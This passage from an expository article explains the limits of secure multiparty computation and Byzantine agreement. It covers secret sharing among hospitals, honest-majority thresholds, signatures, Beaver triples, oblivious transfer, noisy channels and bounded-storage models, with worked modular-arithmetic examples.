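Multiplication is harder. The local products 1, 10 and 6 lie on the product of the two lines, (3 + 2x)(4 + 5x), which is 1 + x + 10x² mod 11. Its value at 0 is 1, which is 3·4 mod 11. (In practice the hospitals would choose a prime larger than any possible result, so that they could tell 12 from 1.) For any polynomial q of degree 2,

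q(0) = 3·q(1) − 3·q(2) + q(3)

and the three products give 3·1 − 3·10 + 6 = −21, which is again 1 mod 11.

If the hospitals stopped here and published the three local products, they would reveal too much. Someone who knows only that the product of two numbers is 1 mod 11 has ten possible pairs. But if hospital 3 sees all three local products, it can reconstruct 1 + x + 10x² and factor it into two lines. Its own shares then fix the scale of each line, which leaves only two possible pairs, (3, 4) and (10, 10). The product polynomial also has degree 2 instead of 1, and another multiplication would raise the degree beyond what three shares can determine.

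The method that Cramer and colleagues describe solves both problems at once. Each hospital treats its local product as a new secret and shares it with a fresh random line. Every hospital then applies the formula for q(0) to the three new shares it has received:

| Secret | New line | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 4x | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 + 3x | 2 | 5 | 8 |
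| 6 | 6 + 7x | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 × first − 3 × second + third | 1 + 10x | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The bottom row contains shares of the product that lie on a line, so the hospitals can keep calculating with them. Each hospital has seen only one point on each line that another hospital drew, and one point gives no information about the secret. When the calculation ends, the hospitals publish only their shares of the final result.

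Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation. If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, then NOT b is 1 − b and "a AND b" is a·b. Every program can be written as a circuit of NOT and AND gates.

Tolerating t colluding participants requires sharing each secret with a polynomial of degree t, and the product of two such polynomials has degree 2t. Determining that product requires 2t + 1 shares, so the number of participants, n, must be at least 2t + 1. With four hospitals and two colluders, for example, the product has degree 4 and requires five shares, but the hospitals hold only four.

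### Two people cannot compute AND

The degree count shows only that this method fails when half the participants collude. A separate argument rules out every other method too. In it, Alice and Bob are trying to find out whether they both want to marry each other. Each has a private bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and they want to compute the AND of the two. If Alice's bit is 0, the AND is 0 whatever Bob's bit is, so she should learn nothing about his.

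Cramer and colleagues assume that a protocol exists that is always correct and perfectly private, then derive a contradiction from two cases in which Alice says no.

1. Bob also says no. He must not learn Alice's answer, so the messages she sent must be ones that she could also have sent with a yes, for some choice of coin tosses. If they were not, Bob could discover that by trying all her possible coin tosses.
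2. Bob says yes. Now there can be no coin tosses with which Alice would have sent the same messages after a yes. If there were, an Alice who said yes and tossed those coins would have had the same conversation with Bob. It would have ended in "no" although both said yes.

An unbounded Alice who answered no can therefore work out Bob's answer after the conversation. She searches for coin tosses that would have made her send the same messages if she had answered yes. If she finds any, Bob answered no; otherwise, he answered yes.

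Alice followed the protocol, so the argument applies even to semi-honest participants. Allowing small errors or small leaks doesn't make a secure protocol possible either. Limiting computing power does help, because a bounded Alice may be unable to carry out the search. Secure two-party protocols for AND exist under hardness assumptions.

The result extends to larger groups. If ten participants had a protocol for AND that was secure against any five of them, Alice could run five of the programs and Bob the other five, giving them the two-party protocol that the result rules out. The limit does not apply to some functions whose output, combined with one party's input, reveals the other's. For example, Alice and Bob can compute the XOR of their bits by telling each other the bits, since each could work out the other's bit from the XOR anyway.

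### Participants who lie

A malicious hospital can report a false share. The shares of the secret 3 were 5, 7 and 9. If hospital 3 reports 10 instead of 9, the three points no longer lie on a line, so everyone can tell that someone lied, but not who. The shares from hospitals 1 and 2 give 3 as the secret, those from hospitals 1 and 3 give 8, and those from hospitals 2 and 3 give 1.

A fourth hospital makes it possible to identify the correct line. Its share is the value of 3 + 2x at x = 4, which is 0 mod 11. Three of the four points now lie on one line, and no other line passes through more than two of them. *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (Asharov and Lindell, 2011) explains that, in general, n shares of a polynomial of degree t allow the participants to correct up to (n − t − 1)/2 errors. When n = 3t + 1, this limit is exactly t, and with one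 participant fewer it is less than t.

Error correction assumes that the original shares were consistent. A malicious hospital could hand out shares of its own input that don't lie on any line, and later decide with its accomplices which value to reveal. Ben-Or and colleagues prevent this with verifiable secret sharing. The dealer, who is the participant sharing a secret, fills a grid with values of a polynomial in two variables that has degree t in each. Participant i receives row i and column i. Participants i and j both know the numbers where their rows and columns cross, so they can compare them without learning anything new. Anyone who finds a mismatch complains publicly, and the dealer has to publish the disputed numbers.

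If more than t participants demand that the dealer publish their data, at least one of them is honest, so the dealer must have cheated and everyone replaces the secret with 0. Otherwise, at least t + 1 honest participants are satisfied, and their data determine the whole grid. An honest dealer never has to publish data that an honest participant received, so the procedure doesn't endanger a properly shared secret.

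Multiplication is again a problem because products have degree 2t, and correcting t errors in a polynomial of that degree requires 4t + 1 shares, while the participants have only 3t + 1. Ben-Or and colleagues therefore made each participant prove that the product it re-shares is correct. Their 1988 paper omitted many details, and Asharov and Lindell published the first complete proof in 2011. For t between a quarter and a third of n, they had to construct a new multiplication step. They corrected further errors in their own proof in 2022.

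### A broadcast channel raises the limit to one half

*Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (Rabin and Ben-Or, 1989) proves that any honest majority is enough without a hardness assumption. The result requires a broadcast channel, on which everyone is certain to receive the same message, and allows a tiny probability of error. Many researchers had suspected that tolerating more than a third of malicious participants would require a hardness assumption.

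Their main tool makes false shares detectable by a method much like the authentication tag a·m + b. Suppose the dealer gives hospital 3 the share s = 9. It also gives hospital 3 a random number y, and gives hospital 1 a random non-zero b together with

c = s + b·y mod p

With p = 101, y = 20 and b = 37, c is 42. When hospital 3 later announces its share, it must also reveal y, and hospital 1 checks the equation. To pass off 10 as its share, hospital 3 would have to reveal 50 instead of 20, because no other y satisfies the equation. It doesn't know b, so it would have to guess among 100 possible values, with a 1% chance of success, or far less with a larger prime. Hospital 1 learns nothing about s before the announcement, because for every value of s, exactly one y satisfies the equation with b and c.

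The dealer might also be dishonest and issue check values that don't match, which would make hospital 1 reject a genuine share. The dealer must therefore issue many pairs (b, c) for the same share. Hospital 3 asks hospital 1 to reveal a random half of them and tests those. Hospital 1 will later accept the share if any of the remaining pairs fits. The test misleads hospital 3 only if every revealed pair is good and every remaining one is bad. With 40 pairs, the probability of this is at most one in 137 billion.

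After the participants discard the false shares, at least t + 1 correct shares remain, which is enough to determine a polynomial of degree t. The participants need the broadcast channel for the complaints and the dealer's replies. Without it, a dishonest dealer could answer each participant differently, and the honest participants would disagree about whether to disqualify the dealer.

The tiny error is unavoidable when a third or more of the participants may be malicious. Ben-Or and colleagues stated that no general protocol for computing every function can then work without error, even with a broadcast channel, and Rabin and Ben-Or proved the same for verifiable secret sharing.

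| Corrupted participants | Grade of security | Channels | Tolerated | Out of ten | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | Perfect | Private | t < n/2 | 4 | Products have degree 2t, and two people cannot compute AND |
| Malicious | Perfect | Private, with or without broadcast | t < n/3 | 3 | Correcting t false shares takes 3t + 1 shares |
| Malicious | Statistical | Private | t < n/3 | 3 | Without broadcast, participants cannot agree on what someone announced |
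| Malicious | Statistical | Private and broadcast | t < n/2 | 4 | Check values expose false shares, but the limit on AND remains |

About ten years later, *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority*, by Cramer, Damgård and three co-authors, reported that one of Rabin and Ben-Or's building blocks is not secure against an adversary who chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running. The paper gave a secure and faster replacement, so the threshold in the table still holds.

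Rabin and Ben-Or also noticed that, oddly, the definition protects secrets only from corrupted participants. If one of three hospitals stops responding, the other two may show each other all their records and finish the calculation. A group that also wants to protect its members' secrets from a curious but honest colleague has to plan for t + 1 colluders instead of t.

### Who might collude with whom

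The thresholds treat every group of t participants as equally likely to collude. When that is unrealistic, the designer can instead list the groups that might collude. Hirt and Maurer found the exact conditions for perfect security in this setting, and Cramer and colleagues summarise them. Perfect security is possible against semi-honest groups exactly when no two listed groups together include all participants, and against malicious groups exactly when no three do.

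Suppose two rival hospital chains have 20 hospitals each. Up to 18 hospitals from the same chain might conspire, but a conspiracy across both chains would never have more than three members. Any three of these possible conspiracies include at most 18 + 18 + 3 = 39 of the 40 hospitals, so the chains can compute any function securely even if 18 hospitals from the same chain (45% of the total) are malicious. A protocol that had to tolerate every group of malicious hospitals up to a given size could tolerate at most 13.

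However, the guarantee applies only if the list is correct. If 18 hospitals from one chain bribed two from the other, the guarantee would no longer apply, even though half of the hospitals would still be honest.

### Agreeing on what someone said

Many more participants must be honest when there is no broadcast channel, because participants who can only talk in pairs may be unable to agree on anything. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studies this problem for groups of processors that have to synchronise their clocks or settle on a sensor reading. A faulty processor might report different values to different neighbours. According to a note by Lamport on the paper, people had generally assumed that a group of three could tolerate one faulty processor.

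The problem is now called Byzantine agreement, after a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Some of these officers, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

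Three officers cannot do this if one may be a traitor. Suppose lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, and lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". There are two explanations:

- The commander is loyal and lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must attack.
- Lieutenant 2 is loyal, and the commander sent the two lieutenants different orders.

Lieutenant 1 cannot tell these cases apart, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat. In the second case, both lieutenants are loyal, but one attacks and the other retreats.

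Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting informal arguments of this kind, which have "proved" false results before. The rigorous version in the 1980 paper shows that no number of additional message rounds helps. The traitor tells each of the others what an honest participant would have said in some other situation. That takes no difficult computation, so limiting the adversary's computing power would not remove the obstacle.

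The result for three officers implies the general limit n > 3t. For example, if a protocol let nine officers cope with three traitors, three officers could run it by each simulating three of the nine. One traitor among them would control only three of the simulated officers, so the three would reach agreement, which is impossible. Even if the loyal officers only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, more than two-thirds of the officers must still be loyal.

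A commander and three lieutenants can reach agreement even if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three reports, counting its own. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three reports are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. To tolerate a larger number of traitors, t, the lieutenants must also relay the reports they receive from each other, over t + 1 rounds. In the original protocol, ten officers who allow for three traitors exchange 3,609 messages to agree on a single order.

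### What signatures change

The three officers fail because lieutenant 2 can invent an order that the commander never gave. If the commander signs orders and nobody can forge the signature, lieutenant 2 can no longer do this. Lieutenant 2 can still suppress an order, and a treacherous commander can still sign two different ones, but the two signed orders prove the treachery.

Collecting this kind of evidence takes care when several traitors cooperate. Suppose a treacherous sender sends everyone a signed 0 and also secretly gives an accomplice a signed 1. The accomplice waits until the last round and shows the signed 1 to Bob but not to Alice. Alice still believes the sender sent only 0, while Bob knows the sender cheated.

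Dolev and Strong published a solution in 1982, which Cramer and colleagues present in a simplified form. A message that arrives r rounds after the start counts only if it carries valid signatures from r different participants, including the sender. Whoever accepts a message adds a signature and passes it on. An honest participant who accepts a message before round t + 1 still has time to show it to everyone else. A message accepted in round t + 1 must carry t + 1 signatures. Since at most t participants are dishonest, at least one of those signatures belongs to an honest participant, who has already passed the message on. All honest participants therefore end up with the same set of messages. If the set contains exactly one message, they use it, and otherwise they use a default.

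Signing messages works for any number of traitors, but only if everyone already knows everyone else's public key and no one can forge a signature. Agreeing on who has which key is itself a Byzantine agreement problem, and an unbounded adversary can always forge signatures that anyone can check.

Forged signatures can make the signed protocol fail even when fewer than a third of the participants are traitors. Suppose ten participants run the protocol, and one is a traitor who can forge the honest sender's signature. The traitor forges a second message from the sender, adds its own signature and passes it on. Everyone accepts both messages and falls back on the default, so a single forger can block any sender's message. The unsigned protocol would have tolerated three traitors among the same ten participants.

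Broadcast can also tolerate any number of traitors, even computationally unbounded ones, if the participants start with suitable secrets. In 1992 Pfitzmann and Waidner showed how participants can do this by using correlated secrets from an earlier setup to make "pseudo-signatures", which convince others without relying on a hardness assumption.

Agreement becomes harder when each participant starts with its own value and the group must adopt any value that all honest participants share. Suppose five of ten participants are honest and start with 0, while the five traitors act exactly like honest participants who started with 1. The group should choose 0, but the messages would be the same if the five with 1 were honest and the five with 0 were the traitors, in which case the group should choose 1. Honest participants must therefore be in the majority, even when messages are signed.

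| Task | What the participants have | Traitors tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast or agreement | No setup | t < n/3 |
| Broadcast | Known public keys, and signatures that are hard to forge | Any number |
| Broadcast | Secrets from an earlier setup, for pseudo-signatures | Any number, even if unbounded |
| Agreement on the participants' own values | Known public keys, and signatures that are hard to forge | t < n/2 |

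Current research still works within these limits. For a bounded adversary and known public keys, *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (2026) gives protocols that tolerate t < n/2 and take a number of rounds proportional to the number of faults that actually occur. These protocols assume a synchronous network, in which every message arrives within a known time. In an asynchronous network, where messages may take arbitrarily long, the paper's protocol tolerates only t < n/3 even with signatures, because participants cannot tell whether a silent participant is faulty or its messages are just delayed.

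Asynchronous networks also make it harder to define a bounded adversary, because an adversary that can delay a message for any length of time can use that time to break the signatures. *Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience and Asymptotically Optimal Time* (2018) therefore limits how many steps the adversary may compute between the sending and delivery of a message. A computational guarantee for such a network thus includes an implicit assumption about time.

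### Private channels are an assumption too

In the protocol with three hospitals, each pair exchanges shares that the third must not see. Anyone who reads all the messages can collect two shares of every secret and reconstruct it. Ben-Or and colleagues assume channels that outsiders can neither read nor alter. Chaum and colleagues state that their protocols are only as strong as the channels, and suggest handing over messages written on paper or using conventional encryption with shared keys.

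In practice most groups would encrypt the shares with public-key cryptography. Asharov and Lindell point out that the guarantee then becomes computational instead of unconditional. An outsider who records all the traffic and later breaks the encryption obtains every share without corrupting any participant, so an honest majority does not protect against this attack. According to Chaum and colleagues, the results would still be correct, but the inputs would no longer be secret.

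To keep the guarantee unconditional, each pair of hospitals can encrypt its messages with a one-time pad. Each pair exchanges two shares per multiplication, which uses 254 bits of pad if the three hospitals calculate modulo 2^127 − 1. A one-terabyte drive of pad for each pair is therefore enough for about 31 billion multiplications in the semi-honest protocol. Protecting against malicious participants takes more work, and the messages then also need authentication tags.

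Not every pair of participants needs a direct connection. Rabin and Ben-Or extended the unconditional protocols, for t < n/3, to networks that can be disconnected only by removing at least 2t + 1 participants. Two participants without a direct link can then send a message along 2t + 1 separate routes. At most t of these pass through a corrupted participant, so a majority of the copies arrive unaltered. To keep the message secret, the sender can split it into shares and send one along each route.

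Broadcast is harder to replace. For t < n/3, the participants can build it from messages between pairs, as the officers do. If t ≥ n/3 and there is no setup, they need something physical, such as a meeting where everyone hears the same words.

A protocol can also use a hardness assumption and an honest majority as backups for each other. Chaum's *The Spymasters Double-Agent Problem* describes a protocol that protects inputs unconditionally against a minority of the participants and computationally against a majority. To read the honest participants' inputs, an attacker would have to both corrupt a majority and break the cryptography.

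### When the adversary reads everything

The full-information model is the harshest common model. It gives the adversary unlimited computing power and gives participants no private channels. In *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* (Efron, 2026), the adversary can read every message and every participant's memory, including all coin tosses up to the present. It can then choose whom to corrupt before the current messages arrive. Only future coin tosses are hidden from it. Efron attributes the renewed interest in this model to quantum computers and to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a device's timing or power use.

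Nobody can keep an input secret from an adversary that has unlimited computing power and can read every message, so secure multiparty computation is impossible. Byzantine agreement is still possible, with the same limit as before, t < n/3, because the officers' protocol contains no secrets for an eavesdropper to learn.

However, agreement may take much longer. Without coin tosses, every protocol needs at least t + 1 rounds in the worst case. Randomised protocols can be faster because the adversary cannot predict the coin tosses, but it can corrupt the participants whose tosses work against it. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (Dufoulon and Pandurangan, 2025) gives a protocol for synchronous networks that takes about t²·log n / n rounds on average. In July 2026 Efron proved that every protocol needs at least about t²/(n·log n) rounds, so the 2025 protocol is close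 to the best possible when t is much smaller than n.

Efron's proof describes how the adversary can keep someone undecided for R rounds:

1. If all the coin tosses were fixed in advance, the adversary could cause the delay by making at most one participant crash in each round.
2. There are at most about n^(cR) such schedules of crashes, for some constant c. At least one schedule must therefore work for a fraction n^(−cR) of all possible coin tosses.
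3. That fraction is tiny, but an adversary who watches the coins can improve its luck. Efron shows that it can force any event of probability p by corrupting about √(n·log(1/p)) participants on average. For p = n^(−cR), this is about √(n·R·log n).

An adversary with t corruptions can afford this as long as R is no larger than about t²/(n·log n).

Suppose a million participants want to tolerate 10,000 traitors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they need about t²/n = 100 rounds if they toss coins, compared with 10,001 without coins. With 250,000 traitors, t²/n rises to 62,500, and the advantage of tossing coins largely disappears. Secrecy speeds up agreement even when the participants' inputs don't need to be kept secret. With private channels, or with a bounded adversary who cannot see the participants' internal states, known protocols finish in roughly the same number of rounds on average,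 however many participants there are.

Much of the delay comes from letting the adversary choose which participants to corrupt while the protocol is running. If it must choose them before the protocol starts, it cannot base that choice on the coin flips, and about log n rounds are enough even when it reads everything and controls almost a third of the participants.

Lewko (2011) recalls in *The Contest Between Simplicity and Efficiency in Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement* that no protocol for asynchronous networks can guarantee agreement without coin tosses if even one participant may crash. Ben-Or and Bracha found randomised protocols in the 1980s, and Bracha's reached the limit t < n/3. In these protocols, when the participants see no clear majority, each tosses a coin and they try again, until enough coins happen to agree. The number of attempts can be exponential in the number of participants.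 Lewko proved that a class of simple protocols of this type cannot avoid the exponential delay.

Valerie King and Jared Saia found the first protocol that withstands a full-information adversary in polynomial time, though it tolerated far fewer traitors. Like later protocols, it combines many coin tosses into one result that all participants can use. If 1,000 honest participants each toss +1 or −1, the total is typically about 32 away from zero, so a few dozen traitors can cancel it by announcing tosses of the opposite sign. They must do this repeatedly to prevent agreement, and over many rounds their tosses stop looking random.

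Huang, Pettie and Zhu used this weakness as a defence. In *Byzantine Agreement in Polynomial Time with Near-Optimal Resilience* (2022), the protocol gives each participant's tosses a weight and lowers it when the tosses look suspicious. It tolerates just under a quarter of participants being traitors and takes time proportional to about n⁴. A few months later, the same three researchers raised the limit to almost a third in *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience via Statistical Fraud Detection* (2022). The participants never learn for certain who the traitors are, but they don't need to as long as the suspicious tosses stop affecting the total.

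These protocols are still slow. For 100 participants, n⁴ is 100 million, while the best proven lower bound grows only in proportion to n. Nobody knows how much of that gap better protocols could close.

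## What can replace an honest majority?

Two people can't rely on an honest majority, because one cheat is already half the group. Without a hardness assumption, Alice and Bob cannot privately find out whether they both want to marry each other, because an unbounded Alice can work out Bob's answer from their conversation. They can do it if they share something besides the conversation, such as numbers from a dealer or a noisy telephone line, or if the adversary has some limit other than computing time.

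### A dealer who leaves before the inputs exist

Suppose Alice and Bob have split two secret numbers, x = 5 and y = 7, into shares that add up to each secret modulo 101. Each can add their own shares alone, but they need help to multiply the secrets. A trusted dealer picks two random numbers, a = 3 and b = 4, computes their product c = 12, and splits all three the same way. Cryptographers call a, b and c a Beaver triple.

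| | Alice | Bob | Sum mod 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60 | 46 | 5 |
| y | 20 | 88 | 7 |
| a | 50 | 54 | 3 |
| b | 90 | 15 | 4 |
| c | 33 | 80 | 12 |
| x − a | 10 | 93 | 2 |
| y − b | 31 | 73 | 3 |

Alice and Bob announce their shares of x − a and y − b, so both learn the numbers 2 and 3. The product is then

xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b) = 12 + 2·4 + 3·3 + 2·3 = 35

Because 2 and 3 are now public, Alice and Bob can each do this calculation on their own shares. Alice gets 33 + 2·90 + 3·50 + 2·3 = 369, which is 66 mod 101. Bob leaves out the public term 2·3, which only one of them should add, and gets 80 + 2·15 + 3·54 = 272, which is 70 mod 101. Their results add up to 136, which is 35 mod 101.

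The announcements reveal nothing about x and y because a and b act as one-time pads. Like a pad, a triple works only once, so *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (Beaver, 1992) calls a list of such products a "one-time table". Beaver's participants had an honest majority and made the table themselves, to save time later. If an ordinary multiplication takes ten rounds of messages, a circuit 100 layers deep needs about 110 rounds with his method instead of 1,000.

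If a dealer supplies the table, two people can use it without an honest majority. They can even compute the AND of their answers to the marriage question. If Alice said no, she learns nothing about Bob's answer by searching, even with unbounded computation, because either answer is consistent with everything she saw for some choice of the dealer's numbers. The dealer can add secret check values, like those in Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol, to stop either of them from announcing a false share.

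### How much can a dealer do?

Suppose Alice and Bob are detectives, each with one suspect from the same list of 101 people, numbered 0 to 100. Alice wants to know whether they suspect the same person. Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, in *On the Power of Correlated Randomness in Secure Computation* (2013), give a protocol for this that takes two messages:

1. The dealer gives Bob a random function, such as P(z) = 7z + 30 mod 101. Alice gets a random number, such as 12, and the value P(12) = 13.
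2. Alice adds 12 to the number of her suspect, 40, and sends 52.
3. Bob subtracts the number of his own suspect, applies P and sends back the result.

If Bob also suspects number 40, he sends P(12) = 13, and Alice sees that it matches. If he suspects number 41, he sends P(11) = 6. Alice then knows that they disagree but learns nothing more, because for each of the 100 other suspects exactly one function P fits what she has seen. Bob learns nothing, because 52 could hide any suspect. He also cannot cheat, because any reply he sends is the honest reply for some suspect. The protocol is perfectly secure even against malicious participants, which is rare.

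The dealer can also handle any other function by writing out a table of all its results, shifting the rows and columns by secret random amounts, and splitting every entry into two shares. Alice and Bob then announce their shifted inputs and combine their shares of the matching entry. They exchange only about as many bits as their inputs and the result contain, however complicated the function is. But two ten-bit inputs need a table of about a million entries, and two 32-bit inputs need 2^64. Ishai and colleagues give evidence that some functions will always need very large stores. If smaller stores were enough for every function, that would give a surprising solution to an old open problem about reading a database without revealing which entry one wants.

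They also found that a dealer can always make perfect security against malicious participants possible if only one person receives the result, but that if both receive it, some functions can't be computed without a small probability of error, whatever the dealer hands out.

The dealer never sees x or y but can still break privacy or make the result wrong. If the dealer tells Bob that a = 3, he can add it to the public x − a and obtain x. If the dealer hands out c = 13 instead of 12, the answer becomes 36 instead of 35. The dealer is in effect a third participant, and Alice and Bob need it not to collude with either of them. Ishai and colleagues point out that three servers can use this method, with one acting as dealer for the other two, if at most one server is corrupted and that server is semi-honest.

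The dealer is therefore a kind of honest majority, but it needs to exist only for a short time, because it can finish its work and destroy its records before anyone chooses an input. Alice and Bob can also buy randomness from several suppliers who don't know about each other, and combine it so that a limited number of dishonest suppliers can do no harm. If some of the randomness leaks, they may be able to extract a smaller, clean supply from the rest. *Secure Computation from Leaky Correlated Randomness* addresses this problem.

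Practical systems often have no dealer, and the participants instead generate the triples with public-key cryptography. The multiplications still don't rely on a hard problem, but generating the triples does, so the whole protocol is secure only against computationally bounded adversaries.

### Choosing in secret

Oblivious transfer, a simpler resource than a table of triples, is also enough. Alice offers two strings, s0 and s1, and Bob receives the one he chooses. Alice doesn't learn which he chose, and Bob learns nothing about the other string.

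Alice and Bob can answer the marriage question with one transfer. Alice offers 0 as s0 and her own answer as s1, and Bob uses his answer as his choice. If his answer is no, he receives 0 whatever hers is, and if it is yes, he receives her answer. In both cases he receives the AND of the two answers, and he tells Alice the result.

To keep the product xy secret for use in later calculations, Alice offers a random bit r and the bit r ⊕ x. Bob uses his bit y to choose between them and receives r ⊕ xy, so he and Alice hold shares of xy. If x and y are each split between Alice and Bob, the product has four terms. Alice and Bob can each compute one term alone, and the other two take one transfer each. Two semi-honest people can evaluate any circuit this way.

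Joe Kilian proved in 1988 that oblivious transfer is also enough when participants are malicious. Two people with access to an ideal version of it can compute any function with statistical security and no hardness assumption. His construction was very inefficient. Ishai, Prabhakaran and Sahai gave a much more efficient one in *Founding Cryptography on Oblivious Transfer* (2008). It uses a protocol that requires an honest majority among a set of servers, which the two people simulate.

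Alice and Bob imagine many servers running an honest-majority protocol on their inputs. They jointly simulate each server with a two-party protocol that only has to withstand semi-honest behaviour. Each of them also uses oblivious transfer to get a secret watchlist of servers whose entire workings they can inspect.

Suppose there are 1,000 servers, the protocol withstands 300 corrupted ones, and each watchlist has 50 names. Bob already sees inside the 50 servers on his own list, so he would have to cheat in more than 250 others to gain anything. The probability that none of them is on Alice's list is less than one in a million.

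Oblivious transfer does not replace everything that an honest majority provides. In a group with an honest majority, the honest members can finish the calculation even if the others quit. If only Alice and Bob take part, Bob may learn the result and quit before Alice gets it, and in general no protocol can prevent this. That may not matter much for a joint medical statistic, but it could matter a great deal in a price negotiation.

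### Where do the transfers come from?

Alice and Bob cannot build unconditionally secure oblivious transfers from scratch, because these would give them an unconditional protocol for AND. Crépeau, Morozov and Wolf write in *Efficient Unconditional Oblivious Transfer from Almost any Noisy Channel* that at least one of the two can break any transfer built from scratch, given enough computing power.

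A dealer can supply oblivious transfers in advance. Alice receives two random masks, r0 and r1, and Bob receives a random bit c and the mask r_c. When Bob later knows which of Alice's strings, s0 or s1, he wants, he announces only whether his choice equals c. If it does, Alice masks s0 with r0 and s1 with r1; otherwise, she swaps the masks. Either way, Bob can remove only the mask on the string he wants.

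Like one-time pads, oblivious transfers get used up. A bound of Maurer's implies that letting Bob choose between two novellas of a million bits each takes at least a million one-bit transfers. Practitioners get around this by stretching a few transfers into many, but that requires a hardness assumption, just as stretching a pad does.

### Noise

Physical noise can replace the dealer. In *The Wire-Tap Channel* (1975), Wyner studied an eavesdropper who has a noisier line than the intended receiver. Suppose Bob receives every bit correctly, while Eve's equipment flips each bit with probability 10%. To send one secret bit, Alice sends 50 random bits whose XOR is the secret bit. Bob recovers it by computing the XOR of the bits he receives.

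Eve can do the same, but her result is wrong whenever her line has flipped an odd number of bits. For N bits, her advantage in the guessing game is (1 − 2·0.1)^N = 0.8^N, or about 0.000014 for N = 50. She is right 50.0007% of the time, and more computing power can't help because the information never reached her.

Better codes waste much less. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman showed in *The Gaussian Wire-Tap Channel* that, for a common type of radio noise, the best rate for secret messages is the main channel's capacity minus the wiretap's. The same formula applies here. Bob's line carries one bit per transmitted bit and Eve's about 0.53, so Alice can send about 0.47 secret bits for each bit she transmits. The million-bit novella then takes a little over two million transmitted bits, and Alice and Bob need no shared key.

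Alice and Bob can even start out worse off than Eve, if they may also talk in public. Suppose a satellite broadcasts random bits, and Alice and Bob each receive 20% of them wrongly, while Eve, with a better dish, receives only 10% wrongly. Bob's bits then differ from Alice's 32% of the time and Eve's only 26%. They overtake her as follows:

1. Alice picks a random bit v, XORs it with seven of the bits she received and announces the seven results.
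2. Bob XORs these with his own seven bits, which gives him seven guesses at v.
3. If all seven guesses agree, he tells Alice to keep v. Otherwise they throw it away.

Bob keeps v about 7% of the time, and is then wrong about it in only 0.5% of cases. Eve also has seven guesses, each more accurate than Bob's. But she can't choose which bits Alice and Bob keep, so her guesses often disagree, and the best guess she can make from them is wrong in 1.4% of cases. Alice and Bob can now correct their remaining errors in public and compress many kept bits into a shorter key about which Eve knows almost nothing. This compression is called privacy amplification. According to Maurer, key agreement is possible even if Alice and Bob receive 49.9% of the bits wrongly and Eve only 0.1%.

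Noise also helps two people who distrust each other. Crépeau and Kilian showed in 1988 how to get oblivious transfer from a line that flips bits at random. Suppose Alice sends each of her random bits twice over a line with 10% errors. In 82% of cases Bob receives two equal copies and can be nearly certain of the bit. In the other 18% he receives one 0 and one 1 and learns nothing about the bit. Alice can't tell which happened. Bob names one bit he knows and one he doesn't, ordered according to which secret he wants, and Alice uses them to mask her secrets s0 and s1.

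A real protocol has to do much more, because Bob is sometimes wrong about the bits he thinks he knows, and Alice might send two different copies on purpose. The original construction needed at least about n^11 transmitted bits for a single transfer, where n is the security parameter. Crépeau, in *Efficient Cryptographic Protocols Based on Noisy Channels*, reduced this to about n^3. For n = 100, ignoring constant factors, that is a million bits instead of 10^22.

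All these guarantees fail if the adversary's line is better than the designer assumed. If Eve lowers her error rate in the wiretap example from 10% to 0.1%, she guesses Alice's secret bit correctly 95% of the time. Nobody can inspect Eve's hidden antenna, so the designer needs a lower limit on noise that holds for any equipment she might own. *On the (Im)possibility of Basing Oblivious Transfer and Bit Commitment* (Damgård, 1998) analysed "unfair" channels, on which honest users know only a range of possible noise levels and a cheater knows the actual level. If the range is too wide, oblivious transfer from such a channel is impossible.

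### An adversary who cannot store everything

Shannon's theorem assumes that Eve sees the whole ciphertext. Maurer avoided this assumption in *A Provably-Secure Strongly-Randomized Cipher* and a fuller 1992 paper by using a public string of random bits too long for Eve to read completely. Alice and Bob use a short secret key to pick a few positions in the string and encrypt with those bits. In the bounded-storage model that grew out of this work, Eve may read and compute as much as she likes, but her memory is smaller than the string.

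Cachin and Maurer, in *Unconditional Security Against Memory-Bounded Adversaries* (1997), worked out what this would take in practice. In one example, a satellite broadcasts 16 gigabits of random data per second for a day, and Eve can store 100 terabytes, a little over half of the broadcast. Alice and Bob use a shared 102-bit key to obtain about six megabytes of fresh pad. Eve knows practically nothing about the pad, except with a probability of about one in 10,000, even if she learns the key as soon as the broadcast ends.

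Alice and Bob can also start without a shared key. Each stores a random selection of the broadcast bits. Afterwards they publicly compare which positions they stored and make a key from the bits they both kept. In the paper's second example, the broadcast lasts two days and contains 8.6 × 10^15 bits, of which Eve can store about half. Alice and Bob each keep 3.3 × 10^11 bits, or 39 gigabytes. They have about 13 million positions in common, which yield a key of 61 kilobytes.

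If Alice and Bob each keep q of N broadcast bits, they will have q²/N positions in common on average, so q must be at least about √N. Since the broadcast must be longer than Eve's memory, her memory can be at most about the square of theirs. Dziembowski and Maurer later proved that no protocol allows a larger gap, and for years the question seemed settled.

Dodis, Quach and Wichs noticed in *Speak Much, Remember Little* (2023) that the proof covers only protocols with a single long transmission. With enough long transmissions, Alice and Bob need neither a shared key nor a hardness assumption, even if Eve's memory is exponentially larger than theirs. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to Eve's memory divided by the square of theirs, and the researchers proved that some such growth is unavoidable.

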